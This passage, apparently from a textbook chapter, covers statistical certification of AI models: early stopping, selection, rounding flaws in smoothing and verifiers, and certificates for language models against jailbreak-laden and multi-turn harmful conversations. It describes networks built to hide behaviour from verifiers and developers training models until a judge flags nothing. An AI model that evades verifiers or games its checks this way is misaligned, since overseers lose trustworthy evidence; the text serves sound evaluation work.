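Suppose that after a failure she keeps testing until the Clopper–Pearson limit drops below 0.003. This takes about 1,580 tests with one failure and about 2,100 with two. At each of these points she has another chance of making a false claim. The table shows how these chances add up.

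| Failures so far | Tests needed for the claim | Chance that she has made the false claim by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2,100 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 2,580 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 3,050 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 3,500 | 12.8% |

If she never gives up, the chance eventually approaches 100%. An odd sample size that no earlier plan mentions is a warning sign.

The simplest fix is to announce the stopping points in advance and divide δ among them. If δ is split equally among six stopping points, a claim after no failures requires about 1,600 tests instead of 1,000. Horváth and colleagues used this method for smoothing in 2022, with up to four stages. Each stage used between 100 and 120,000 noisy copies and was allotted a quarter of δ.

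Sequential tests allow a decision after every sample. In 1947 Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two candidate values of a probability. After each result, the engineer divides the probability of all the results so far under one value by their probability under the other, and stops once this ratio is large or small enough. No valid test needs fewer samples on average if one of the two values is true, but the engineer rarely knows which values to compare.

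Confidence sequences avoid that difficulty because their limits are valid at every sample size at once. Voráček (2024) constructs two of them for smoothing in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. The first updates its interval only when the number of copies doubles, and allots 1/(k(k+1)) of δ to the k-th doubling. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never total more than 1, however long the test runs. At the 17th doubling, with 131,072 copies that all agree and δ = 0.001, the radius is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a fixed plan with the same number of copies.

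The second construction uses imaginary bets. To test whether the hit rate could be q, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each noisy copy, divides their current wealth between "hit" and "miss". A correct bet on a hit pays 1/q times the stake, and a correct bet on a miss pays 1/(1 − q) times the stake. If the hit rate is q, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So if it reaches 1/δ, the engineer can rule out q.

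Voráček's gambler bets a fraction (h + ½)/(t + 1) of the wealth on "hit" after h hits in t copies. Against q = ½, successive hits multiply the wealth by 1, 1.5, 1.67 and so on, and it passes 1,000 times its starting value at the thirteenth hit in a row. The engineer can then conclude at δ = 0.001 that the class has a majority. A fixed plan would need 10 hits in a row, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra copies here.

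Voráček measured how many copies each method needs on CIFAR-10 to decide whether an input has a certificate at a given radius. At a radius of 0.5, the betting method took 531 on average, the doubling method 635 and the four-stage method 1,976. At a radius of 2.0, the averages were 2,130, 2,670 and 4,623, respectively.

### Reporting the best of several results

Selection causes the same problem without any early stopping. Suppose a developer has 20 models, all with p = 0.003, and runs 1,000 tests on each. Each model has about a 5% chance of passing them all, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If the developer reports only that model and gives an upper bound just under 0.003, the bound is false. A valid bound would need to use δ/20 in place of δ, which doubles the bound to 0.006. Running fresh tests on the chosen model is usually better, because the developer can then use the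 whole of δ. CERTIFY draws a fresh sample after choosing a class for the same reason, and the ε-net theorem uses a larger sample to allow for thresholds chosen afterwards.

Selection can also produce a set of results that no single model achieves. In the 2019 ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues, the certified accuracies of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0 come from two classifiers with different noise levels, σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0. A manufacturer has to choose one of them. The classifier with σ = 1.0 reaches only 38% at a radius of 0.5, and the one with σ = 0.25 cannot certify anything beyond a radius of 0.95.

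A better statistical method can also give engineers a new way to select favorable results. Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson limit by adding a random number w between 0 and 1 to the calculation, which brings the coverage to exactly 1 − δ. If all n copies agree, the limit becomes (δ/w)^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and δ = 0.001, w = 0.5 gives a radius of 3.84σ and w = 0.01 gives 4.07σ. If w is below 0.001, the radius is infinite. The guarantee holds if the engineer draws w once, but an engineer who redraws it a thousand times and keeps the largest radius has a 63% chance of certifying an infinite one.

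The remedy for all these cases is to write down the plan before sampling. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies whole runs of a controller, requires the engineer to fix the event, the noise levels, the fallback rule and the stopping rule before drawing the first sample.

### Dependent samples and reused test data

If an engineer tests a thousand frames of video from ten drives, and the frames within each drive are nearly identical, the engineer has effectively run only ten independent tests. Without a failure, ten independent tests give an upper bound on p of 26% at 95% confidence, and a thousand give 0.3%. Failures in consecutive frames suggest dependence, but the engineer can't use this sign when no frame fails. The engineer can take one frame from each drive, or treat the drive as the unit and count how many drives contain a failure.

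The model itself can also make the tests dependent. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, so it would pass any shorter test. A model that stores earlier inputs or keeps learning during use needs a reset before each test, and the guarantee then covers only the model in its reset state.

Reused test data are harder to detect. The theorems assume that the developer finalized the model before anyone drew the sample. Suppose a laboratory reuses the same 1,000 test inputs and tells the developer only "pass" or "fail" after each test. After ten such answers, the developer could have arrived at any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models. A union bound over these replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(1,024/δ), so a test with no failures supports a bound of 0.0099 at 95% confidence instead of 0.003. A developer who sees which inputs failed can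 patch them one by one without changing p noticeably, and then only a test on fresh inputs can give a valid bound.

### Inputs in use that differ from the reference distribution

If the reference distribution contains only daytime photographs, samples from it cannot bound the failure rate at night. Suppose a test shows that the failure probability p on the reference distribution is at most 0.003, but 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind that this distribution never produces. The model may fail on all of them, so the failure probability in use could be as high as 0.99 × 0.003 + 0.01, or about 0.013. More samples from the reference distribution would reduce only the first term.

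In general, the bound increases by at most the total variation distance between the test distribution and the distribution in use. An engineer can show that this distance is large by using a second classifier to tell inputs in use from test inputs. If it is 60% accurate on a balanced set, the distance is at least 0.2. If it cannot tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed, just as a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one found nothing. The reliable fix is to draw and label a new sample from actual use, and to repeat this as conditions change.

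This problem affects certified accuracy, which depends on the inputs in the test set. It does not affect a certified radius for one input, because the engineer's own program generates the noise.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

A program that implements randomized smoothing can only approximate Gaussian noise, because it stores numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and rounds after almost every operation. Voráček and Hein show that this can void the smoothing theorem's guarantee.

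Their classifier takes a single number x and returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a is 210/255, or about 0.824. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal. On a machine that rounds to three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to a gives 0.836. Subtracting a leaves 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836, so the classifier returns class 1. Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.0123. Subtracting a gives −0.812, and adding it back gives 0.012, which is not 0.0123, so the classifier returns class 0.

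In ordinary computer arithmetic with σ = 0.5, the classifier assigned class 1 to essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of the input a. The procedure certified a radius of 1.26 with a simple Hoeffding limit, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would give 1.9. But the input 0 lies within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, and the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there because only 46% of the noisy copies got class 1. Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

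The theorem relies on the overlap between the noise clouds around two nearby inputs. Rounding can shrink this overlap, because a noisy pixel value may be possible for one image and impossible for the other. Voráček and Hein found that, for two images that differ by at most 2/255 in any pixel, the chance that a noisy pixel value from one could also come from the other can be below 99%. Across half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this leaves an overlap of about 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or 2 in 10 million. The votes at one image then carry almost no information about the other.

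Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before it reaches the network. A rounded pixel can take only finitely many values, so a program can compute their probabilities to any precision and sample the values directly, using random 64-bit integers. Across 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the chance of even one wrong pixel is below 4 in a million. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 with reused noise, but 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image.

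For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the repair never changed certified accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. Rounding had probably not distorted published results much, then, but the papers reporting them contained no proof of this. For the one-number example, the repaired procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

Rounding inside the network does not void the theorem, because smoothing allows any base classifier, including one with rounding errors. Rounding in the final calculation of the radius does need some care. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes computing an interval that contains the exact result of each step and reporting the lower end as the radius. In one MNIST example, the error was only in the 13th decimal place.

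### Rounding in deterministic certificates

A deterministic proof has no sampling error, but it usually applies to a network that computes in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally proven correct. The certifier certifies robustness to perturbations of size r if the margin exceeds L × r, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. It calculates in exact fractions, but the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

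Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested. At first, they appeared only for inputs very close to the decision boundary and for r between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but in 16-bit arithmetic r reached 0.009. A search among ordinary test images at the usual disturbance sizes found none. For these networks, the results confirmed Voráček and Hein's expectation that rounding errors in Lipschitz-based certificates would be very small.

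Murray then changed the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the network stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at r = 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 370 (7.9%) of the certificates for CIFAR-10. The certifier could not detect the change because it does not check the arithmetic that the network uses.

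Murray's repair keeps L and adds a second term, so the margin must exceed L × r plus a proven limit on the effect of rounding anywhere within distance r. A larger L would not help, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check still takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a more precise run of the network recover most of the loss. A proof assistant checked the theory, apart from some standard facts about matrices, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code.

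### The verified model and the deployed model

The order of additions also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down. Combining the two large numbers first gives 1. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the software, the hardware and the number of images processed together.

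Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on details such as the number of images processed at once. On the same graphics card and with the same software, one of them classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten. Ordinary networks would not change so drastically, but a sound verifier ought to detect whether a network can.

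Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the hidden behaviour in a network where numerical precision triggers it. In three other networks, the order of additions triggers the hidden behaviour. All ten configurations found it in the easiest of these, four found it in the middle one, and none found it in the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the middle network to luck, because they prove that the underlying methods give no guarantee when the order of additions is unknown.

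They do not offer a complete fix. They expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of additions, and will have to add in that same order itself. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

A smoothing guarantee takes less work to repair. The engineer can run the tested and installed versions of the base classifier on the same noisy copies of an input and count disagreements. If there are none in 10,000 copies, the two versions disagree on at most 0.07% of copies at δ = 0.001, and she can subtract this from the lower limit on the hit rate. In the example with σ = 0.5 and 99% agreement, the radius falls from 1.145 to about 1.13, and the total δ rises to 0.002. The same check detects differences caused by compressed weights or a changed image format. It cannot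 restore a deterministic proof, because two versions can agree on every sampled input and still differ on the worst-case input.

### Faulty random numbers

Programs usually compute random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Suppose an engineer divides 100,000 noisy copies among ten graphics cards and forgets to give each card a different seed. All ten then produce the same 10,000 noise vectors. If the model classifies every copy the same way, she reports a radius of 3.81σ, but her data support only 3.20σ. Identical vote counts from all the cards would reveal the mistake.

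Subtler faults come from converting uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones, which also involves rounding. Voráček and Hein know of no smoothing certificate that failed for this reason, but they avoid the conversion anyway, so their method assumes only that the computer can produce fair coin tosses. Someone who controls the model or the random numbers can also cause failures deliberately, so a certifier should obtain both in a way the developer cannot influence.

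### The risk that δ leaves out

The stated δ covers only the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a false report. If u is the chance that some assumption is false, the total chance of a false report can be as high as δ + u. With δ = 0.001 and u = 1%, this is 1.1%, and lowering δ to one in a billion reduces it only to 1.0%. A deterministic proof has δ = 0, but its assumptions can still be false. Any estimate of u is a judgement about software, data and people, because no theorem gives its value.

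In experiments, Blohm and colleagues found violations in 8% of runs although δ was 1%. This gives a rough idea of the possible gap, but it is weak evidence about other systems.

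## Do these guarantees carry over to language models?

The theorems about counting failures apply to language models without change, because they need only independent tests that each end in a pass or a failure. The methods that protect every input within a given distance are much harder to transfer, because even the smallest change to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token (a word or part of a word), whereas a pixel can change by a fraction of a brightness step.

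The number of changed tokens doesn't reliably indicate which changes matter. Deleting "not" from a question about drug safety reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every token and keep the meaning. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also write a new prompt, so no small ball around a known prompt contains all the prompts an engineer worries about.

Outputs are also harder to check. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and it usually generates tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Engineers often use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether each answer counts as a failure.

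### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, argue that a yes-or-no certificate is of little use for a language model, because it is easy to construct a prompt on which the model fails. They instead bound the probability that the model answers a random prompt correctly. An engineer writes a program that generates prompts, which defines the reference distribution, then runs the model on a sample of them and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for this probability. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret.

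In this work, the program draws a chain of linked facts from either PrimeKG, a medical database, or Wikidata5m, a general-knowledge database. It then writes a multiple-choice question and supplies passages that contain the facts. A question might ask which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. A harder version also shuffles the passages and adds distracting ones. Simple text matching marks the answers, so no judge is needed.

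Each certificate uses 250 prompts and holds with 95% confidence. The table gives the lower and upper limits on the share of correct answers, averaged over nine types of medical question and 50 general topics.

| Model | Medical | Medical, distractions | General | General, distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97–100% | 92–98% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 97–100% | 85–95% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
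| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96–99% | 89–96% | 72–83% | 43–56% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 93–98% | 75–85% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 91–97% | 84–92% | 50–63% | 33–45% |

Distractions lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on general questions by almost 30 points, more than twice the width of either interval. The choice of distribution therefore matters more here than sampling error.

A hospital can conclude from a single certificate, with 95% confidence, that the model answers at least the stated share of such generated questions correctly. The certificate doesn't cover questions that doctors write themselves. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, not to the averages in the table or to a ranking based on them. An engineer who wants all 50 general certificates to hold at once can divide δ by 50, which makes the intervals about 1.7 times as wide. *Certifying Reading Comprehension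 in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) presents the method under a narrower name, which fits better because the passages contain the answers.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistics to pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender or race of the person mentioned. A program puts the same random text in front of both prompts, and a bias detector compares the two answers. Some of the random text is meaningless, and some is made of altered jailbreaks, texts that get around a model's safety training. Each certificate uses 50 draws at 95% confidence.

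On one set of prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without added text. With altered jailbreaks added, the average bounds were 80–96% for GPT-4, 22–42% for Mistral-7B and 92–100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 50 draws, even a model that is never biased can't get a lower bound above 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%. Claude's result is therefore close to the best possible, but it doesn't show whether the model is biased in 1% of cases or in none. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model that refuses every request would also get the best possible bounds.

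These certificates require someone to write the generating program. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a language for writing such programs. The paper's examples include certificates for medical questions and for whether a model reveals private email addresses.

### Certificates for whole conversations

People often get a harmful answer from a model over several turns. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify five-turn conversations about 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. A conversation fails if the judge, GPT-4o, classifies any answer as revealing the harmful information. For each goal and distribution, they draw 50 conversations and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of failure.

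In one of the four distributions, the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one. The theorem still applies because the whole conversation counts as one test, like a whole drive in the earlier video example. The table gives the median limits on the failure probability for this distribution.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% |
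| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% |

An interval of 0–7.1% means that the judge found no failure in 50 conversations, and 0.1–10.6% means that it found one.

The figures again depend on the distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the interval was 2.8–20.5%, corresponding to about 9% of conversations, when the program picked its questions independently of each other and sometimes added a jailbreak. In the table, the interval for the same model and goals is 19.5–46.7%, corresponding to 32% of conversations.

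The lower limits also apply to attackers, because an attacker who knows the most effective conversation succeeds at least as often as one who draws conversations at random. If a random conversation makes the model fail with a probability of at least 54%, so does the most effective one. The upper limits, like those from random disturbances, don't apply to attackers. These certificates can therefore prove a model unsafe, provided the judge is right, but they can't prove it safe against a determined person. If no failure turns up, the lower limit is zero and they can't prove the model unsafe either, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out.

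Guarantees for longer conversations require either more assumptions or more computing. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99% whatever came before, multiplying these probabilities shows that the whole conversation is safe with a probability of at least 95% over five turns, but only 37% over a hundred. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a tighter bound. It assumes that conversations move between a limited number of regions in an embedding space, which represents texts as lists of numbers, and that the safety margin changes in a regular way from turn to turn. An engineer would have to check both assumptions for her own model.

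The same multiplication affects agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by operating software. An engineer can avoid it by counting each complete task as one test. If a thousand independent tasks finish without a failure, the usual bound of 0.3% applies per task, however many steps each task takes. This requires a thousand full runs, each from a clean starting state.

### Outputs too rare to observe

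After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows about 300 failures in the next 100,000 uses. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on small models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model choose a particular next token. The researchers selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and prompt distribution, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

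Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose the output appears only if the prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. The engineer samples from a distribution in which one prompt in ten contains the word, and gives each prompt that produces the output a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. If a tenth of her prompts produce the output, she estimates its probability as 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

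Importance sampling estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over many runs equals the true probability. This is a theorem, but it doesn't limit the error of any one run. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁸ and the new sampling distribution finds the failing prompts in only one run out of a thousand. That run returns 10⁻⁵ and the other 999 return zero. The average is right, but an engineer who did a single run would almost always conclude that the failure never happens. Importance sampling also can't improve on the zero-failure bound without some knowledge of where the failures are, because making some prompts more likely makes others less likely.

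Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding a prompt that produces it. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal numbers just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns n records into n² artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the rare output. The result is correct on average if the two parts are independent. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and no theorem bounds the resulting error.

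Wu and Hilton compare the methods using the loss p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, where p is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both beat the best constant guess. However, these scores include a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer testing a real model wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work in the same setting with a new estimator, GA-AMLS, that also uses internal activations.

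### Forecasting large deployments from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with full-sized models. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a specified harmful output. If the output's wording is fixed, they can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities in one run, so even a prompt that the model refuses a million times in a row can be informative. However, the calculation leaves out other wordings in which the model might reveal the same harmful content.

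Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in a large deployment. They convert each elicitation probability e in the test into a score, −ln(−ln e), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. In effect, they assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor.

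For example, suppose the top 1% of test prompts start at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold step gives 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, although no test prompt came close to that.

In the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. They tested two Claude models and their base versions with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment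 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If this figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

None of these percentages is a proven error bound. They describe how the method performed in particular experiments, and the straight line rests on extreme value theory, which leaves the same gap at finite sample sizes as it does in CLEVER. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fitting only ten points makes the result sensitive to chance and that a small test may not capture the extreme tail. For instance, one prompt in 30,000 might use a language in which the model always complies. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 97% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the forecast would remain at 1.7%, but a deployment of 100,000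 prompts would have a 96% chance of containing at least one. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

### Smoothing and exhaustive checks for text

Smoothing can protect a text classifier, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, with random word deletion in place of Gaussian noise. Suppose each noisy copy keeps every word with a probability of 10%, and an attacker replaces three words. All three are deleted from a copy with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the filter then receives the same text as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore change the share of copies labeled harmful by at most 27.1 percentage points. If that share is at least 80% for the original prompt, it stays at or above 52.9% after any replacement of three words. For four words,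 the guaranteed share is 45.6%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate fails.

This guarantee doesn't cover inserted words or a complete paraphrase. The filter also has to work with only about five words of a 50-word prompt. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues) addresses synonym substitution instead, because earlier certificates relied on word deletion or simple denoising. Such a guarantee requires defining which words count as synonyms, and it doesn't protect against other changes.

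Chaudhary and colleagues object to smoothing in *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of their bias paper. As with images, the certificate covers only the smoothed model, which they say takes orders of magnitude more computation to run than the original. Smoothing is also harder to apply to open-ended answers, because two noisy copies of a prompt will rarely produce the same paragraph, so there may be no majority answer to certify.

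Erase-and-check, a method Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses an exhaustive check instead of sampling. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The engineer runs the filter on the full text and on the versions with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions. One of these versions is the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the method also blocks the extended prompt.

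The proof holds only if the attacker leaves the original prompt intact and the filter flags it as harmful. If the filter misses 10% of harmful prompts, the guarantee covers only the other 90%. Each harmless prompt has 21 chances of a false alarm, so with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, the check would block 19% of harmless prompts. The number of versions to check also grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere, reaching 166,751 for a 100-token text with up to three added tokens.

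### When the judge is wrong

Most of these results depend on someone recognising a failure, and a Clopper–Pearson interval covers only the rate of failures that the judge reports. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts, and the judge misses 10% of failures but raises no false alarms. The judged failure rate is then 18%. If the judge flags 1,800 of 10,000 answers, the 95% interval runs from 17.3% to 18.8% and excludes the true rate of 20%. Judging more answers would only narrow the interval around 18%.

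If the engineer knows that the judge misses exactly 10% of failures, she can divide both limits on the judged rate by 0.9, which gives 19.2% to 20.9%. Usually she has to estimate the miss rate. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen failures and the judge catches 90 of them. The 95% interval for the judge's detection rate is then 82.4% to 95.1%. Dividing the upper limit on the judged rate by the lower limit on the detection rate gives 18.8%/82.4%, or 22.8%. Each limit is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, so by the union bound 22.8% is a valid upper limit on the true failure rate at 95% confidence. If people label only ten failures and the judge catches nine, the limit rises to about 34%. A safe model produces few failures, so labelling enough of them can be the most expensive part of the test.

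False alarms can make the lower limit far too high. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, about 92% of the flagged answers are false alarms. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-4o as a judge, but their largest lower limits would still be high even if it were a fairly poor one. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, the lower limit of 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1 would fall only to 49%. But the single flagged conversation behind an interval of 0.1–10.6% could easily be a false alarm.

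The detector used for the bias certificates agreed with people in 76% of cases. If it did no better on the certified prompts, people might judge as few as 72% of answers unbiased when the detector classified 96% as unbiased.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds such corrections into a hypothesis test. The test estimates the judge's detection and false alarm rates from a small set of human-labelled answers, then uses a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model at the actual sample size. Because the judge's rates are estimated, the test is less likely to approve a safe model than it would be if they were known exactly. If the judge is poor, using only the human labels may work better.

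All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the tested model's answers as on the labelled ones. A developer who trains a model until the judge flags nothing may remove the failures that the judge detects and leave the others. If the judge misses all the remaining failures, the corrected estimate is still zero, because zero flags divided by any detection rate is zero. People could find these failures by checking a fresh random sample of the answers that the judge passed, provided the failures are common enough to appear in the sample.

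## How should a certifier use a bounded estimate?

A certifier decides whether a system may go into use. Before testing starts, she needs a required value, which is the highest failure probability she will accept. Suppose an AI model watches a conveyor belt and stops it when a part jams, which happens about 200 times a year. If the factory can accept one missed jam every five years, the model may miss at most one jam in 1,000, so the required value is p = 0.001.

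She then compares the required value with the unfavourable end of the interval. For a failure probability this is the upper limit, and for a minimum distortion, a robust accuracy or a certified radius it is the lower limit. If the model misses one jam in 2,000 tests, the observed rate of 0.0005 is half the required value, but the 95% upper limit is 0.0024, so the test doesn't justify approval. It doesn't show that the model is unacceptable either, because that would take a lower limit above 0.001. Six misses in 2,000 tests would be enough, since the one-sided 95% lower limit would then be 0.0013.

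### An acceptance test for one failure in a thousand

The certifier can make two mistakes. False acceptance means approving a model whose p is above the required value, and false rejection means refusing one whose p is below it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the chance of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the chance of false rejection the producer's risk.

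The simplest acceptance rule for p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence allows no failures. It requires at least 2,995 tests to keep the chance of false acceptance at or below 5%.

The confidence level does not limit the rate of false rejections. A model with p = 0.0005, half the maximum allowed, passes with probability 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵, or about 22%, so the certifier would reject it about 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a p of about 0.000017, which is 1/58 of the maximum allowed.

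A larger test that tolerates some failures is much less likely to reject a good model. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of false acceptance.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Chance that a model with p = 0.0005 passes | p at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 0.000017 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 0.000075 |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 0.00025 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | 0.00036 |
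| 20 | about 29,060 | 94% | 0.00048 |

In 2,995 tests, a model that just meets the required failure rate fails three times on average, and a model with half that rate fails 1.5 times, a difference easily obscured by random variation. In 29,060 tests, the averages are 29 and 14.5, so the two models are much easier to tell apart.

Butler and Finelli found the same effect in tests that run until a chosen number of failures has occurred. They wanted to distinguish a system that fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average from one that fails ten times as often. When the chance of wrongly rejecting the better system is held at 5%, a test that ends at the first failure accepts the worse system about half the time, compared with about 2% of the time for a test that ends at the third.

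The certifier has to choose a row before testing starts. She also has to decide how many times a developer may retry after a rejection, because each permitted attempt needs its own share of δ, as does each planned stopping point.

### Failures too rare to test for

To show at 99% confidence that p is below one in a million, an engineer needs about 4.6 million tests without a failure. If each test is one run of an image classifier and takes a tenth of a second, the tests take a little over five days on one machine. If each test is a ten-minute drive, they take almost 88 years of driving. This procedure would also reject many good models, since one with p = 10⁻⁷ passes only 63% of the time.

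Some requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the rule that a civil airliner should have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They consider this limit reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But demonstrating that rate by testing, at 95% confidence, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

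Butler and Finelli consider a flight control program that processes ten inputs per second. If the program is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, its failure probability per input must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program with exactly that failure probability would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

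One possible way to avoid such long tests is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

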